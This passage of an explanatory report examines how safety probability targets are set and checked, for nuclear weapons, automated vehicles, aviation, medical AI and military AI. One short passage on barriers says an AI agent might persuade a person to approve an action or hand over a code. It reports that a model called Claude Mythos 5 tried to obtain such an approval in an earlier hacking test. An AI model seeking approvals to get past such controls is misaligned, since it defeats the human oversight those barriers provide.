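Stevens wanted a design whose safety people could check without having to trust a calculated probability. His department proposed to predict how a few simple parts would behave in an accident, build the weapon around that behaviour, and invite sceptics to challenge the predictions. Sandia had worked out the main idea by mid-1969 and turned it into a complete system, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, in 1972. It uses three principles:

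- Isolation keeps electricity and other energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. These parts sit in a protected space, called an exclusion region, that metal barriers enclose.
- Incompatibility means that the weapon responds only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Designers avoid common supply voltages, for example, and use a complex pattern called a unique signal.
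- Inoperability means that an essential part of the weapon fails permanently before the isolation does.

A strong link is a switch in the barrier that blocks energy until it receives the right signal. According to Weaver, a wrong signal locks it permanently in the safe position. A weak link is a part, such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in a fire. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. In a fire, the lock may eventually soften, but by then the ice cream has melted and the weapon can't work.

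Suppose the weak link always fails at 200°C and the strong links hold up to 600°C. A fire can break the isolation only if it heats the strong links to at least 600°C, and by then it will have destroyed the weak link, as long as the two parts never differ in temperature by 400 degrees or more. This is true of both short and long fires, so engineers don't need to know how common each is. They do need to show that a fire can't heat one side of the weapon so unevenly that a strong link fails first. The House Armed Services Committee's report describes the strong and weak links as sharing the same environment, which helps prevent this.

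Sandia calls the result assured safety, meaning that isolation lasts until the weapon has become permanently unable to detonate.

### Two barriers at one in a thousand

*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that analyses and tests gave confidence in a failure probability below one in a thousand for a single strong link, over a very broad range of abnormal environments. Two independent strong links therefore give a probability of one in a million. One link opens only for a code from the operator, and the other only for a motion that matches the weapon's intended flight. For normal environments, Wolfgang describes a third barrier of the same quality, which brings the combined probability to one in a billion. Designers assume that this third barrier is already lost in an accident.

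A one-in-a-thousand claim takes about 3,000 failure-free tests to support at 95% confidence, so it is much easier to check than a one-in-a-million claim. But as with redundant software, multiplying the two links' failure probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently. If the second link fails in a tenth of the accidents that defeat the first, both fail in one accident in 10,000, and the weapon misses the target by a factor of 100. Testing each link separately would not reveal this dependence.

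Weaver acknowledges that independence gets harder to achieve as a system becomes more complex. The most obvious exception to independence is a long fire, which would eventually damage both strong links. The weak link helps here because once it has failed, the weapon is safe even if both strong links then fail together.

### Nature in the worst possible order

Donnell writes that a single accident may combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity. Designers should assume these happen together or one after another in the "worst possible order". For example, a crash might crush the barrier before the fire reaches the weak link, and a broken cable might then supply current.

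This approach assumes the worst case, even though accidents are not aimed at the weapon's weak points. The assumption is useful because it removes the need for an operational profile of accidents. If a weapon stays safe in the worst order, nobody has to estimate how often that order occurs. In practice the assumption has limits, because the Department of Defense's rules refer to "credible" abnormal environments, and somebody has to judge which are credible.

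The approach also assumes that no enemy is involved. Lightning is very unlikely to produce the unique signal by chance, but a person who knows the signal could send it every time. The one-in-a-million figure therefore does not cover sabotage, which codes, guards and other separate controls protect against.

### Were the numbers ever demonstrated?

An expert panel of Drell, Foster and Townes reviewed nuclear weapon safety for Congress and concluded that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively", for all contingencies, that weapons met limits such as one in a million. The panel also found that many weapons lacked the features meant to meet such limits. Walske had predicted in his letter that development time and cost would not increase, but 22 years later only 52% of US weapons had the system of strong and weak links, and the rest did not meet the safety criteria. One of these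 was the warhead of a short-range missile carried by bombers, which stayed on alert aircraft until June 1990 even though experts had warned about it since 1974.

The panel also reported that some weapons were more dangerous than people had believed. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate a nuclear detonation in three dimensions, and the results showed that the earlier two-dimensional models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Strong links do not protect against an impact, which can detonate the high explosive without any electrical signal. In the Trident II missile, for instance, the warheads sit around a rocket motor. If the motor exploded, fragments might hit a warhead's explosive at several points, a case that Walske's one-point rule does not cover. Donnell noted in 2011 that there were still no design requirements for accidental detonation from several points.

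Weaver, a Sandia engineer, argues that designers can predict how a weapon will respond even without knowing the details of the accident, because its safety features are passive and fail safe. He concludes that a properly implemented design meets the one-in-a-million limit in any type of accident. Sandia supports this with computer models, tests of parts and whole weapons, and inspections of stockpiled weapons.

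This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can list every accident, but it is less convincing against the possibility that the designers have misunderstood their own weapon, as they once misunderstood charred circuit boards. *Chasing the Black Swan* (Jones, 2023), written at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, describes a continual concern about undiscovered flaws. Even a small doubt matters when the limit is one in a million. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that the two strong links fail independently, and that if they are wrong, both links fail together in one accident in a thousand. That doubt alone adds a probability of one in a million, which is the entire limit.

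One in a million is therefore better understood as a design requirement backed by a strong engineering argument than as a measured failure rate. The panel recommended that, in any dispute, the burden should be on proving a weapon safe. It also wanted a separate "red team" for each weapon to search for dangers the designers had overlooked. Donnell describes a similar system of reviews within and outside the laboratories, and concedes that some aspects of a design can never be as perfect as the term "assured safety" implies.

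### Does a learned model have a melting point?

Brewer suggests in *Nuclear safety design principles & the concept of independence* that these ideas may help in other fields where failures have severe consequences. For AI, the easiest part to borrow is the conditional target. A developer could promise at most one dangerous error per 10,000 road signs in heavy snow, without forecasting how often it will snow heavily. The developer would still have to define heavy snow and, to be 95% confident of meeting the target, run about 30,000 tests in it without a dangerous error.

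Weak links are much harder to copy in software. A capacitor fails at a certain temperature because of what it is made of, and the fire that threatens the strong links also destroys it. Snow can make a sign reader unreliable without affecting the computer that runs it. The software keeps producing answers, and nothing physical ensures that it will stop before they become dangerous.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for a melting point as a weak link. Confidence would have to fall below a cut-off before dangerous errors began, in every condition the system could meet. The classifier tested on ImageNet-O did not come close to meeting this requirement. A second model monitoring the first would not provide two independent strong links if both have trouble with the same inputs.

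Engineers can build something closer to a weak link for conditions they can measure physically. Suppose a delivery robot reads signs reliably in fog until visibility falls to 30 metres. A separate sensor could cut power to its motors when visibility drops below 50 metres, so the robot stops before its sign reader becomes unreliable. As with the weak link, the safety argument depends on a margin engineers can test, not on a forecast of how often fog will occur. The sensor would not help with an unfamiliar sign on a clear day.

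Stopping also has to be safe, as it is for a nuclear weapon after an accident but not for a car on a freeway.

### Protections outside the model

Isolation is easier to transfer because engineers can build barriers that don't depend on what the model has learned. They can fit a mechanical speed limiter, use a motor too weak to injure anyone, or require a physical key for a dangerous action. They can also add a timer that cuts the power unless a person resets the timer. Engineers can test these devices separately and often understand them from basic physics.

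If a barrier prevents a certain harm whenever it works, then

P(harm) ≤ P(barrier fails)

The right-hand side does not include the model's failure rate. Suppose the robot has a speed limiter and a bumper switch that cuts the power, and either is enough to prevent a serious injury. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, and the failures are independent even in snow, the risk of a serious injury is at most one in a million per demand. This would hold even if the model gave a dangerous command every time it snowed. Engineers would still have to check that ice could not jam both devices at once.

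Such barriers work only if they can block the harmful action without blocking the useful one. A speed limiter can't stop a slow robot from obstructing an ambulance. A simple device can't easily distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a right one, or a false warning by an AI system in nuclear command from a real one.

Incompatibility also gives less protection when the system inside the barrier can plan. A crash could produce the unique signal only by chance, but an AI agent might persuade a person to approve an action or hand over a code. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get such an approval in the hacking test described earlier. Engineers can't use random signals to estimate how likely the barrier is to fail against such an agent. They would have to treat the agent as a possible attacker and test whether it can get the approval it needs.

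## How do civilian rules treat unforeseen conditions?

Civilian safety rules deal with unforeseen conditions mainly by limiting where a system may operate and monitoring it after release. Only aviation sets a fixed maximum failure probability, one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, and regulators don't apply that number directly to software. Road rules compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Medical regulators judge each device by its measured accuracy, and the EU's general law on AI lets the developer set the numbers.

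### The operational design domain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how manufacturers can get approval for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer declares the operational design domain, which may be limited to certain areas, weather and times of day. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light level, lane markings and type of road, and anticipate when it is about to leave the domain. At the boundary it must stop in the safest possible place, and it may continue only after checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

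This protects people only if the vehicle detects the boundary. The regulation's list of conditions to recognise does not include road works or temporary lane closures, where Waymo's cars have failed repeatedly in the United States. Manufacturers can add these conditions.

Inside the domain, the vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the 2022 text defines as a higher overall risk than manually driven vehicles pose in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives a suggested figure for new systems of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, including some of its definitions.

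The suggested number is an average over the whole domain. If 1% of hours are foggy and no deaths occur in the rest, the average allows one death per 100,000 foggy hours. Confirming even the average by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death.

One of the regulation's requirements is much stricter. If another vehicle cuts in and is closing at speed v, in metres per second, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

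v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

The 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, and the 0.25 allows for reaction time and for the brakes to build up force. At 60 kilometres per hour the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, "independently of environmental conditions". The rule resembles a conditional target with an allowed failure probability of zero. On ice that allows braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 4.4 seconds to avoid the collision by braking. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to leave such ice out of the domain.

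The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must monitor their performance after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

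### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. An example is a camera that works as designed but can't read a sign against low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, illustrated here with a sign reader:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight | A snow-covered sign that engineers know the reader gets wrong |
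| Unknown | An unusual sign that nobody considered but the reader gets right | An unusual sign that nobody considered and the reader gets wrong |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the system or by removing the scenario from the operational design domain. They first have to find the unknown unsafe scenarios, for example through road tests and simulations with unusual combinations of conditions. They aim to make both unsafe groups acceptably small, since nobody can show that the unknown one is empty.

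Limiting the domain helps less with unknown scenarios, because a manufacturer can't exclude a condition that nobody has thought of. Geographical limits are a partial exception, since a service that keeps to a few streets avoids hazards that occur only elsewhere, including those its engineers didn't foresee.

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must similarly test "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations and should not limit themselves to values already observed. But these tests do not show how often a vehicle will meet a situation that was not tested. The most direct evidence for that is a long record of driving.

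### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long such a record would have to be. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the standard formula for failure-free tests, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

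Assessors usually know something about a vehicle before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, included this knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao applied to dependent tests. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the vehicle's fatality rate is at most ε, and wants to support a less strict limit p. In the worst case without fatalities, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the vehicle meets the limit are approximately

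θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate and ε to a hundredth of it. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is initially 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

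The lower figure depends heavily on the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could base this belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, if they can check the subsystem without relying on machine learning. But that subsystem would also have to recognise danger in conditions its designers did not foresee. This method also can't support a claim stricter than the original goal ε, however many miles the vehicle drives without a fatality.

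Fatalities make the task much harder. With 43 deaths, the standard method needs about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. The conservative method needs 79 billion miles, even with the same 90% initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all such figures are prohibitively high.

### Miles from another city

The calculations so far assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also considered a company that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and wants to start in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, all those miles count there too. If the assessor is 99% confident, the vehicle needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles in the new city, rising to about 170 million at 80% confidence.

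The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that were enough in the first city because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only there. The assessor believes only that the second city is probably no worse. The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

Extra miles in the first city reduce the miles needed in the second only up to a point. At 80% confidence, a very long record in the first city increases the number needed, because it supports the explanation that the first city is exceptionally safe for the vehicle, which is compatible with the second being worse.

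A developer could instead make a more modest claim about the near future. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how far a record without accidents supports further operation. Let P be the initial confidence that the driving system has no dangerous design faults, and let x be the unknown chance that a faulty system would have got through the past record without an accident. The probability of getting through k times as much further operation is then at least the lowest value, over all x from 0 to 1, of

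(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

With P at 90% and k at 5, this is 94%. A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident could therefore run for another ten with roughly 94% confidence of no accident. If a factory keeps adding cars at a steady rate, the fleet completes the same amount of future operation sooner, so a year without accidents supports only about another year and a half.

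This is a useful way to decide how quickly to expand, but it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a system relying on machine learning has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues also show that at 50% confidence, past operation supports further operation only about a fifth as long. The simple calendar-time figures also assume that the company keeps using the cars in the same places and ways. A move to a snowier city would break this assumption even if the number of cars stayed the same.

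### When the log records only "failure"

The records may leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvres. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred.

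In their example, the assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. But if it fails once after 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the original confidence, while one who knows the type needs about 10 trillion.

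The assessor who knows more needs more evidence because a good monitor might almost never allow a dangerous manoeuvre, so allowing even one strongly suggests that the monitor is bad. The calculation can't take this into account when the log records only "failure". If the initial evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes that kind of mistake, no number of later successes can restore the conservative assessor's confidence.

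A calculation that is conservative for the recorded data can therefore be dangerously optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest value. They note that logs may also lack details about operating modes. Their results apply only between major software updates or changes in the environment, so a company would need another method after a change such as the start of winter.

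### Waymo's 82%

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the mileage in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. Over the full mileage, that is about 841 fewer crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths, but reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

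Independent research supports the overall direction. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 68% fewer of these than for human drivers, including 81% fewer that caused injuries.

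The averages hide large differences between crash types and cities. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, a count that includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. The institute found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo, however, reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to the parts of the city where its cars drive. The gap between them shows how much a comparison can depend on what people count.

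A rare but dangerous condition would barely affect the total. Suppose Waymo's cars had crashed at ten times the average human rate during an extra 0.1% of their miles. This would have added about ten injury crashes and lowered the reduction from 82% to 81%. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, so the clustered failures at freeway closures don't affect it. Those failures caused no reported collisions, so a crash rate would not have included them even if freeways had been counted. The cities where Waymo operates have little snow, and Waymo combines results from many versions of its software.

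Waymo defends the average because it measures the effect of replacing today's drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. An injury avoided at an intersection counts as much as one that happens at a road closure. Waymo also points out that human mileage data rarely include conditions such as time of day, and that dividing its own miles into smaller groups makes results less certain. It cites a RAND model in which deploying somewhat safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

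The crash comparison strongly supports allowing the cars to drive in conditions like those they have already met. It gives much less support to claims about snow or a new version of the software. Waymo decides whether a release is "safe enough" before releasing it, using a safety case rather than the crash comparison.

The comparison also can't directly show that a car meets the UN's standard of a competent human driver. Waymo explains that nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, so it instead uses such a driver as a benchmark in simulated conflicts. On monitoring after release, IIHS found that US reporting rules don't require companies to disclose their mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for those that withhold it.

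### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's safety target comes from dividing up an acceptable accident rate. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as the complete loss of flight control, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one per billion flight hours for each condition.

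The target is an average per flight hour, but the calculation can explicitly include harsh conditions. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, advises engineers to give ordinary icing a probability of 1. A failure that is catastrophic only in ice must therefore meet the target as if ice were always present. This works like a conditional target, since the safety claim doesn't weaken if an airline moves its aircraft to a colder region. The rules also require designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

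These rules don't assign software its own failure probability. Because every copy shares the same design faults, regulators instead require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would do more harm. That approach depends on tracing each part of a program back to a written requirement, which engineers can't do for the individual parameters of a neural network.

EASA's *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) addresses this problem for AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain for each learned component, show that their data cover it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it. Developers should also set a statistical limit on how much worse the component may perform on new data. Training has to finish before the component enters service. In November 2025 EASA proposed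 formal specifications based on this work.

Available statistical bounds are far too loose to support a failure probability of one in a billion for a neural network alone. A developer could still meet the aircraft-level target by adding conventional safeguards, such as a simple backup that takes over whenever the network's commands would exceed safe limits.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

In a well-known example from medicine, a model performed worse outside its developer's tests. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

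They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a stay with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan figure was 63%. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Part of the difference from Epic's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a new patient population, but it does show that a hospital needs to test such a model on its own patients.

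The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets no general maximum failure probability for AI. A developer states the device's intended use, including the patients it is for, and submits evidence of its performance. A developer who expects to update the model, for example by retraining an image classifier for new scanners, can also submit a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it don't need another application.

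The plan covers drift that the developer foresaw, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices an unexpected change, such as a new disease that alters what a normal scan looks like. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 therefore recommended tracking how devices perform in use, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance over time.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

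Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems the law classifies as high-risk, treats ordinary failures separately from attacks. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup systems as one solution. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to exploit weaknesses, for example by corrupting training data or submitting inputs designed to cause mistakes.

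A natural adversarial example can fall under either paragraph. If a traveller happens to upload a photograph that a classifier gets wrong, that is an error to guard against under paragraph 4, but if a fraudster finds the same photograph and submits it deliberately, paragraph 5 applies. The classifier gives the same wrong answer in both cases, but the fraudster can repeat the failure at will.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 9 requires them to test it against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, but a system could meet an average threshold and still fail badly in one condition.

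These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that the law firm Cooley says appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own rules.

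### When a restriction fails

| Rules | Number | Conditions | Response when conditions fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UN road rules | No binding number; the EU suggests one death per ten million hours | The declared operational design domain | The vehicle detects the boundary and stops |
| Aviation | One in a billion per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | Certified flight conditions, with some hard ones assumed present | The crew or a backup system keeps the aircraft flying |
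| US medical device rules | No general number | The intended use and patients | Clinicians overrule the device, and the developer corrects or withdraws it |
| EU AI Act | Thresholds that the developer chooses | The intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | A backup takes over if there is one, and the developer corrects or withdraws the system |

These responses all require a person or system to recognise that conditions have changed. A car can detect heavy rain with a sensor, but it may mistake a lane closure for ordinary road. A doctor may not know that a sepsis model is missing patients, because the model raises no alert for them. In such cases, regulators can act only after enough failures have become known, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

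## Can military AI be held to a probability target?

Armed forces can hold an AI system to a failure rate in conditions that testers can name and reproduce, such as snow or an unusual camera angle. Nobody has shown how to confirm a very small probability, such as one in ten million, across everything that could happen in a war or a nuclear crisis. Analysts would have to multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a single unusual situation can weaken all of them.

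### The case for a number

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that this promise is not enough, because AI can mislead the people who remain in charge. They want states to agree on a limit for the probability of accidental nuclear launch, and suggest one in ten million per year.

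Their model is the regulation of nuclear reactors in the United States. Early rules required every reactor to have certain safety features, such as backup systems, regardless of how likely each accident was. A government study in 1975 began to calculate those probabilities, and the regulator did much more of this work after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 it had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Such a rule fixes the result and lets the operator choose the method. The regulator compares it to requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver or an automatic device opens it.

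A numerical limit would apply to any technology, which matters because states will probably use AI in different parts of their command systems, and AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Under such a limit, human control would also count as one safeguard among several, with its own failure rate. Saltini and Pan point out that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, so a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

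The proposed number still needs a clearer unit, as the limits for nuclear weapon accidents did before 1968. Saltini and Pan do not specify whether one in ten million applies to each state or to all nine nuclear-armed states together, which changes the target by a factor of nine. A rival also could not easily check a calculated probability, because the calculation would depend on secret details of the command system. Saltini and Pan see a similar problem with detailed prescriptions, which they consider less practical than broad safety goals because they would be very hard to verify for AI.

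About 80 years without an accidental launch can't confirm that the proposed limit is being met. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only annual probabilities above roughly 4%, about 370,000 times the limit. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysing the system's parts.

### From false data to a launch

Saltini and Pan propose to do this with an event tree, a diagram of the ways one event can lead to an accident. In their example, an AI system invents data about an incoming attack. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may notice the error when they check the original data from the early warning system. If the operators miss it, the false data moves up the chain of command, and somebody recommends a strike based on it.

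Suppose that the leaders who receive the recommendation are a third safeguard. If false threat data enter the system r times a year, then

yearly launch probability ≈ r × P(systems miss the error) × P(operators miss it, given that the systems did) × P(leaders act on it, given that both did)

Analysts would repeat this for every other event that could start such a sequence and add up the results. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove some of the riskier uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

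If each of the three safeguards fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. The system can then meet the limit of one in ten million per year only if false threat data enters it no more than once every ten years. At NORAD's 1980 rate of two or three random faults a year, the risk would be about 25 times the limit, even with independent safeguards.

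### One hard case in a thousand

Now suppose that one false alarm in a thousand arrives in very confusing conditions. An opponent might be holding a large military exercise, the communication links might be overloaded, and everyone might already expect an attack. In these conditions each safeguard fails half the time. The probability that all three fail is then

0.001 × 0.5³ + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.000126

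or about 1.3 in ten thousand. This is 126 times the figure for independent failures. To stay within the limit, false data could enter the system only once in about 1,300 years.

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard cases account for most of the joint failures, with 99% happening in the confusing conditions. The table shows how this affects each branch of the tree.

| Branch of the event tree | Independent failures | One false alarm in 1,000 is hard |
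|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard fails | 1% | 1.05% |
| The second fails, given that the first did | 1% | 3.3% |
| The third fails, given that the first two did | 1% | 36% |
| All three fail | 1 in a million | 1.3 in 10,000 |

Testing each safeguard separately would hardly reveal the problem, because each one's average failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%. Telling these rates apart would take well over 100,000 tests.

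Multiplying along the branches of the event tree gives the right answer as long as each probability takes the earlier failures into account, but these conditional probabilities are hard to measure. In this example, the first two safeguards fail together in about one false alarm in 2,900. To collect 100 cases that properly test the third safeguard, the armed forces would have to simulate about 290,000 false alarms from start to finish, with real crews.

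Testers who already knew about the confusing conditions could create them in an exercise and discover the 50% failure rate after a few dozen attempts. They would need many more tests to discover failures under conditions that nobody had thought of.

An annual average can also hide the most dangerous periods. If one in ten false alarms during a crisis occurs in the hard conditions, all three safeguards fail together in about one in 80 of all false alarms during a crisis. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles in 1983, but he might have found it much harder to dismiss a warning of 500 during a confrontation.

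Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these calculations deal poorly with human and organisational factors. They say this is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection that are highly unlikely to fail simultaneously, and they recommend the same for nuclear command. This is sensible, but it does not supply the missing probability, because someone still has to show that the layers are unlikely to fail together in a crisis.

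### A new angle, snow and friendly aircraft

Reactor engineers can at least learn from many similar plants that run much the same way for decades, but wars differ from one another and change as they go on. Three cases show how much ordinary changes in conditions can matter before an enemy tries to deceive the system.

In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson said it had learned from images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. As with ImageNet-O, a rule that handed low-confidence cases to a human would rarely have applied.

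Project Maven is a Pentagon effort that uses AI to find objects in images and other sensor data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell to around 30% in snow. These figures are several years old, and newer models are probably better. They also measure recognition, which differs from the probability that someone attacks the wrong object, because analysts check what the software finds.

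Testers can measure both failures by photographing tanks in snow and missiles from above, then stating a separate accuracy for each condition. A single accuracy figure for all conditions would have misled a commander whose war began in winter or who had just received a new sensor, but neither case shows that a probability target is impossible.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, batteries of the US Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles covered the many types available worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery that shot down the Tornado was also waiting for some of its communications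 equipment, and it received no reply from the electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves.

Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so almost every aircraft the Patriot radars tracked was friendly. Designers had built the system to face many more threats than this. Because of this change in base rates, even a low rate of misidentifying friendly aircraft could produce more false targets than real ones.

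The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, giving the units millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. The board concluded that with so many chances, even very unlikely failures could lead to shootdowns. If there were two million such observations, two shootdowns would be a rate of one per million, so the system could have met a one-in-a-million target per observation and still killed three airmen in under two weeks. A target per sortie, or for the whole campaign, would have been far more useful to the pilots.

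The board's explanation also shows why the average is incomplete. Electronic identification had performed poorly, as training exercises had repeatedly shown before the war. Failures probably clustered wherever that safeguard was weak, rather than evenly across millions of observations.

### An outdated record in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, while US forces were attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Estimates of the dead range from 157, in a UN mission's report, to at least 182, according to Iranian state media.

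The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the base, and officers at US Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported the same for CNN, citing two people who knew the preliminary findings. Just Security, a legal analysis site, explains that the agency had labelled the building a military target when it still belonged to the base.

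The role of outdated data is therefore fairly well established, although the evidence comes from officials and others who spoke to journalists. The role of AI is much less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven system recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believed that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

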